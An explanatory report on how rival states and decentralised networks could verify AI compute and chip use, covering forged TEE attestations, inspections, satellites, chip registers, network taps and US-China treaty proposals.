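Witness reports can be faked, as happened on Helium, a wireless network that pays people to run radio hotspots. Its hotspots confirmed one another's positions by reporting which radio signals they could hear. Some owners registered false locations and had groups of their own hotspots vouch for each other. Helium tightened its rules for believable signals and barred a list of suspect hotspots from earning these rewards. Selecting witnesses at random and requiring them to put up a stake makes such groups more expensive to assemble, but it can't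 show that nine accounts belong to nine different people.

### How open networks reacted to forged attestations

Some blockchain networks had relied on TEE signatures to safely admit machines run by strangers. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a physical attack on four of them, including Secret Network, which hides users' data from the operators of its machines. They joined Secret Network's test network with a forged Intel attestation and received the secret seed that its machines share. Their paper recommended that such networks stop letting arbitrary machines become trusted members.

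Secret Network said that users' data and funds were safe, attributed the weakness to Intel's processors and pointed to protections in a recent upgrade. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Secret Network lets machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without manual approval because Microsoft vouches for them with its signature. Other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a network vote. Phala, another of the four, says it now lets anyone verify that its cloud runs only on listed processors in verified data centres.

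Every network that published a response already had entry controls beyond the attestation or added them afterwards. An operator with a genuine TEE at home may therefore have to find a sponsor or move its server to a large cloud, so these networks lose much of the openness they had advertised.

### Who is behind a "trustless" network

Each kind of evidence that decentralised systems accept depends on something an attacker could buy, steal or control. Supporters often call these systems "trustless", meaning that users don't have to rely on any particular person or company. The term is fair for a network in which no single operator can change an answer.

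| Evidence | What the user has to trust | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated jobs | An honest majority, or one honest operator if the network investigates every disagreement | Operators who secretly work together |
| Sampled jobs with a stake | Unpredictable checks, honest checkers and the value of the token | A low token price, or one very valuable job |
| Open challenges | At least one honest challenger, and the majority that runs the blockchain | Nobody watching, or missing data |
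| Timed hardware tests | The chip maker's published specifications and the design of the test | A shortcut, or a real GPU that answers for others |
| Proofs of inference | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | A flaw in either |
| Location witnesses | Enough witnesses who are independent of one another | One owner with many accounts |
| TEE signatures | The chip maker, and whoever keeps the machine secure | An extracted key, or a dishonest custodian |

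A network that relies on a token can become weaker when the token's price falls, even if its software doesn't change. In the sampling example, an operator had to risk losing more than $12 for honesty to be more profitable than cheating. If the operator deposited $15 worth of tokens and their price fell by 80%, the stake would be worth $3, and cheating would become profitable. A network can demand larger deposits, but then fewer people can afford to join.

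Networks with thousands of independent operators may also rely on a single chip maker. Automata provides programs on 11 blockchains that check Intel attestations, and researchers showed on a test network that a forged report could pass its check. Some projects that use Automata add other controls. For the rest, having many operators does not protect against forged reports, because every machine's identity depends on keys that Intel certifies.

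Darkbloom, a newer project that runs AI models on people's own Macs, relies on Apple rather than Intel for attestations. A single company, Eigen Labs, runs the system that coordinates the machines. Users who trust both companies may find this acceptable, but it does little for those who want to avoid relying on large technology companies.

The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to reduce dependence on chip makers and custodians by using open chip designs that outsiders can inspect. Its chips would regenerate their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which an attacker's probing would tend to destroy. The research on signing keys alone is a four-year programme, and the initiative still has to study whether a complete processor of this kind is feasible.

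## What evidence would rival states accept from each other?

Two rival states that agree to limit AI development have to get their evidence from each other. Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations until outsiders have tested it. China would control the sites that American officials need to check, and Huawei or another Chinese company might have designed the chips. American officials would have little reason to believe a report signed with Huawei's key, because Beijing could order Huawei to certify something false. Other Chinese data centres run on Nvidia's chips, and Chinese officials would worry that those chips may send foreigners more information than the treaty allows.

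Rival states have not yet agreed on what evidence of compute and location they would accept from each other. In September, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that in November the two presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work.

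Rules for AI-enabled weapons are among the hardest to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates the verifiability of such rules as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious work. It rates rules about computing in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after the same effort. States can already verify agreements to pool money or chips for a shared project, because a joint institution lets its members see where the resources go.

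### What four proposals would accept

Four proposals describe in detail the evidence that could support a treaty. They differ mostly in how much they rely on site visits and on devices that do not yet exist.

| Proposal | Evidence available soonest | Evidence that needs development | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Inspections, cameras and a chip register | Location reports from chips; secure processors beside them | Inspections at once; at least two years for secure chips |
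| Harack and colleagues | Satellite images and intelligence, for the broad picture | Monitoring devices in data centres, and a data centre that both sides have verified | A few years of serious effort |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Network taps, physical sensors and more secure chips | Depends on research progress |
| Ansari | Inspections and rough power monitoring | Operation counters in chips; proofs of training | Six to more than eight years |

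*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways of locating chips, inspections and reports from the chips themselves, and both depend on a secure supply chain. Inspectors can't count chips diverted between the factory and the declared site, and a state that controls a factory could leave out the reporting feature or weaken it. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could watch them all. The paper assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating, so it looks for measures that would, for example, make a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long.

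Harack and colleagues start from four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The first is that developers can spread training over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors can't ignore small ones. The second is that better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of computing far more capable. The third is that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. The fourth is that a treaty may have to cover that work too, so inspectors can't simply ask to read the code. A method that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

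*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification: chip security features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance without the others. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, at least one would catch it about 98% of the time. A hostile state would try to make them fail together, for instance by giving the secret work to a small, loyal team that can also tamper with the sensors.

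### Finding sites that nobody has declared

Inspectors can visit only the sites that somebody has declared or discovered. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals and finds that they focus mostly on chips already under supervision. The paper concludes that the search for hidden chips will fail first as developers learn to do more with less computing.

Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment, its most distinctive feature. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster that size, like the one in the Johor example, could reach 10^26 operations in less than ten months. Three hidden sites of 9,000 chips each could together reach 10^26 in under four months if they could train a single model efficiently. Satellite images don't require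 the observed state's consent, and they reveal little beyond a building's size and type.

Electricity records can narrow the search for a training run, which draws a lot of power for weeks. But the suspect state may own the power company that supplies the records, and meter readings would also reveal how busy a military site is. Ansari adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this method.

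A central register would be fairly easy to keep for new chips because so few factories make them, but existing chips would be harder to register. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million have an identified corporate owner. They attribute another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. If someone had hidden 1% of that last group, that would be about 34,000 chips, more than three times the number in the Johor cluster.

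A rival could also use a complete register as a list of targets in a war. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

States can also spy on each other, which doesn't require the suspect's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But this evidence is hard to use in public, because a government that shows an intercepted message may reveal how it intercepted it. If the government keeps the message secret, other countries have to take the word of an interested party.

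Employees are another source of evidence. OpenAI publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of the 287 had an independent 1% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one does is 94%. For a vetted team of 30, it is 26%. Small teams become more practical as AI systems take over engineering work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests giving staff regular private meetings with the other side's verifiers, so that a whistleblower doesn't stand out by asking for one. The verifiers would have to keep to an agreed list of questions, or the meetings would become a way to collect trade and military secrets.

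### Inspectors, cameras and switched-off chips

At declared sites, inspectors could count the chips, check the identity of a random sample and install cameras. They could also monitor every entrance that equipment passes through, as American and Soviet inspectors did at the gates of each other's missile factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that states could set up this gate monitoring in less than two years.

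Inspectors would learn the building's layout, its capacity and perhaps the design of its network. In nuclear arms control, hosts limit what inspectors learn by escorting them everywhere. The operator of an AI data centre could do the same and point cameras only at racks and doors. But cameras can't show what the chips are computing, and the same 10,000 accelerators might be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next.

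The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require a state to switch off a site's chips if the treaty's verification body can't get enough assurance about how they are used. Inspectors or approved devices would then keep checking that the chips stay off. This evidence is strong and exposes almost nothing, because a chip without power isn't computing. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off 10,000 H100s would cost their owner about $175 million a year in lost rental income, a good reason to accept closer monitoring instead.

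### Sensors on cables and power lines

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. A tap between individual chips captures enough to check a declared workload in detail, and possibly enough to steal the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the strongest taps would require companies to redesign networking hardware that they treat as proprietary. The data would also have to be unencrypted, unless the host shared the key.

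*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes taps on the link between a data centre and the outside world. Its "Secure Gateway Device" would record the traffic so that both sides can verify it later. This exposes less, though the traffic still includes customers' questions and the model's answers. The records could help detect a site taking part in training spread over several places, but they would reveal much less about a run that stays inside one building.

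States could also limit the traffic by treaty instead of reading it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers groups of, say, 128 chips that exchange data quickly among themselves but slowly with everything else. Sending text at 10,000 tokens a second takes less than 0.1 megabytes a second. Training across groups needs far more capacity, because the groups have to exchange updates to the model. For a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full update is 800 gigabytes, which takes 22 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second.

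Inspectors could confirm such limits with cameras and ordinary networking equipment, without seeing any code. But training methods are improving, which makes the limits less effective. Ansari cites research on distributed training that needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which would cut those 22 hours to 13 minutes. He also describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained on machines that exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. A treaty would therefore have to allow for tighter limits, which would also make it harder to offer image or video services.

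Power meters and other physical sensors reveal less than taps, since they measure how hard a chip is working without recording its data. If the declared work should keep a cluster busy 60% of the time and the sensors indicate 95%, something is missing from the declaration. Small discrepancies are harder to interpret. With a 5% margin of error, a 10,000-chip site could hide the work of 500 chips. Those 500 chips would need 19 months to reach 10^25 operations, but the hidden chips at 20 such sites, working together, would need a month.

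A state might also disguise one kind of work as another, perhaps accepting 20% slower training to do so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests letting inspectors read the code once while they record the chips' power pattern during permitted work. Later power readings would have to match that pattern. The host would reveal its code only briefly, but even that may be too much for a military system.

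### Re-running work on equipment that both sides trust

Signed training records and re-running part of the training could show whether a declared run happened, but neither rival would want the other to do the re-running alone. The host would have to give its model to a competitor if this were done in the verifier's data centre, and the host could rig the result if it were done in its own.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a small "trusted cluster" that divides control between the verifying state and the host state. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips. The host controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and decides how much information may go out. The host sends in its model, data and code, and the cluster reruns a randomly chosen part of the work. Ideally, the only output is "pass" or "fail".

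A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, while a 400-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter contains 6.4 trillion. The verifier therefore can't steal the model through the answers. It might still learn something valuable from a few well-chosen questions, such as whether the model uses a particular secret technique, so the host will want to approve the questions in advance. But the verifier will want to keep some of them secret, because a host that knows the questions can prepare for them.

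The verifier's choice of chips also creates problems. If the original run used Huawei chips and the American verifier repeats it on Huawei chips, a hidden function in them could falsify the test. If the verifier uses Nvidia chips instead, the host has to convert its code, and the results will differ slightly even if everybody is honest. Simulating the Huawei chips on other hardware would avoid both problems, but one expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead at about 10,000 times, so simulation could check only tiny samples.

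### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden ways to enter or control a device) in the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. The regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents. It cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking on exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors that would allow remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer added that they have no kill switches or spyware.

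The regulator offered no technical evidence when it summoned the company, and it may have had commercial or diplomatic motives. But its concern had some basis, since the Chip Security Act was before Congress at the time. An American export officer can believe an Nvidia chip's report because of the chip's factory key and signed firmware. To a Chinese official, those same features mean that a company subject to American law decides which firmware runs in Chinese data centres.

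Nvidia's denial can't settle the matter, because engineers can't prove that a chip has no hidden function just by using it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how a real check might work. The designer would disclose the design, and the other side would take a random sample of chips apart layer by layer, scan them and compare the scans with the design. Building software that can make this comparison reliably is still an open research problem, and Nvidia would have to show its designs to a country with its own chip industry. The states could also give the right to approve firmware to a body they both accept, instead of leaving it with Nvidia.

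American officials would have similar doubts about Huawei's chips. Among threats from states, Ansari considers a compromised supply chain more serious than laboratory attacks, because taking thousands of chips apart is impractical, while one change at the factory can affect an entire production run.

A chip feature that only reports information should be easier for states to accept than one that can also switch the chip off. Ansari rates remote shutdown as politically speculative, since few countries would let a foreign government disable their data centres. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details. A tap that can copy traffic but cannot send anything to the chip could not be used to shut it down, so the host would only have to worry about where the copies go.

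### What arms control offers, and where the comparison fails

Rival states in arms control have long needed instruments that neither fully trusts the other to supply. They agree on a simple design and produce more units than they need. The inspecting state picks some at random and takes them apart to look for anything that would let the host cheat. The host takes others apart to look for hidden transmitters, and the two sides use the rest.

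The same method could work for network taps. A 10,000-chip site with one tap per eight-chip server needs 1,250 taps. If the host had secretly altered 5% of them, inspectors who took apart 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered tap. The host might not let a used tap leave the building, because it could contain secrets, so inspectors would have to examine it on site. In the meantime, they can rely on seals. The IAEA records the random marks inside its metal seals before using them and checks the marks again afterwards, which makes it difficult to replace a seal with a copy.

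Nuclear negotiators have also tried to hide sensitive measurements from the people making them. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device that would measure a weapon component behind a barrier and show only a green or red light. Its task was roughly to check whether the object contained enough plutonium of the right kind. This is much simpler than checking whether a training run followed the rules, but they still never used the device under a treaty.

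Other differences make AI harder to monitor than nuclear material. Border guards can detect plutonium by its radiation, but Ansari notes that chips have no comparable signature. A stolen model can be copied without using up any material. The nuclear inspection system took decades to build, while AI is changing much faster. But only a few factories make advanced chips, which gives inspectors a starting point, much as enrichment plants do for nuclear fuel.

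### Whether existing hardware is enough

The proposals seem to disagree about how long verification would take, partly because they are estimating different things.

| Evidence | Ansari | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Deployable now | Highly feasible within a year |
| Remote detection | Rough power monitoring deployable now | Satellite images highly feasible within a year |
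| Chip register | Near-term | Highly feasible within a year |
| Pings | Near-term as software; more research for tamper-resistant hardware | Highly feasible in two to four years |
| Re-running or proofs of training | Needs research and development | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Needs research and development | Under two years to design and test, then fitted to existing chips |

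Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty needs most, such as operation counters inside chips, are mostly among the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the new features. Work that began when his paper appeared in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. He expects the small group of countries that make advanced chips to lose its hold on the market between 2032 and 2036, after which it could no longer insist on these features. If that happens in 2032, only the fastest schedule would finish in time.

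Harack and colleagues are more optimistic because their plan doesn't wait for new AI chips. States would add simple monitoring devices to existing data centres and build one shared site for sensitive checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also favours separate devices in the short term, partly because of cost. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. But separate devices can be less precise, and a treaty might need millions of them.

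How much new hardware a treaty needs therefore depends on what it forbids. Inspectors, traffic limits and switched-off chips could support a ban on very large training runs with existing equipment, provided that both states admit foreign inspectors to every important site and few chips are hidden. Verifying a treaty that allows large runs but regulates their data or requires particular safety tests means examining the computing itself. Current chips probably can't provide evidence of what was computed if a state is determined to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* correctly argues that more physical access can often replace missing technology, but access is what rival armies and intelligence agencies are least willing to give.

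New devices will meet the same suspicion as Nvidia's chips if only one side designs them. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discussed how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026). They expect any workable arrangement to need further testing and the involvement of governments and companies. Joint work could begin on something that exposes few secrets, such as a power sensor or a tamper-evident case, well before the two governments agree on what a treaty should limit.
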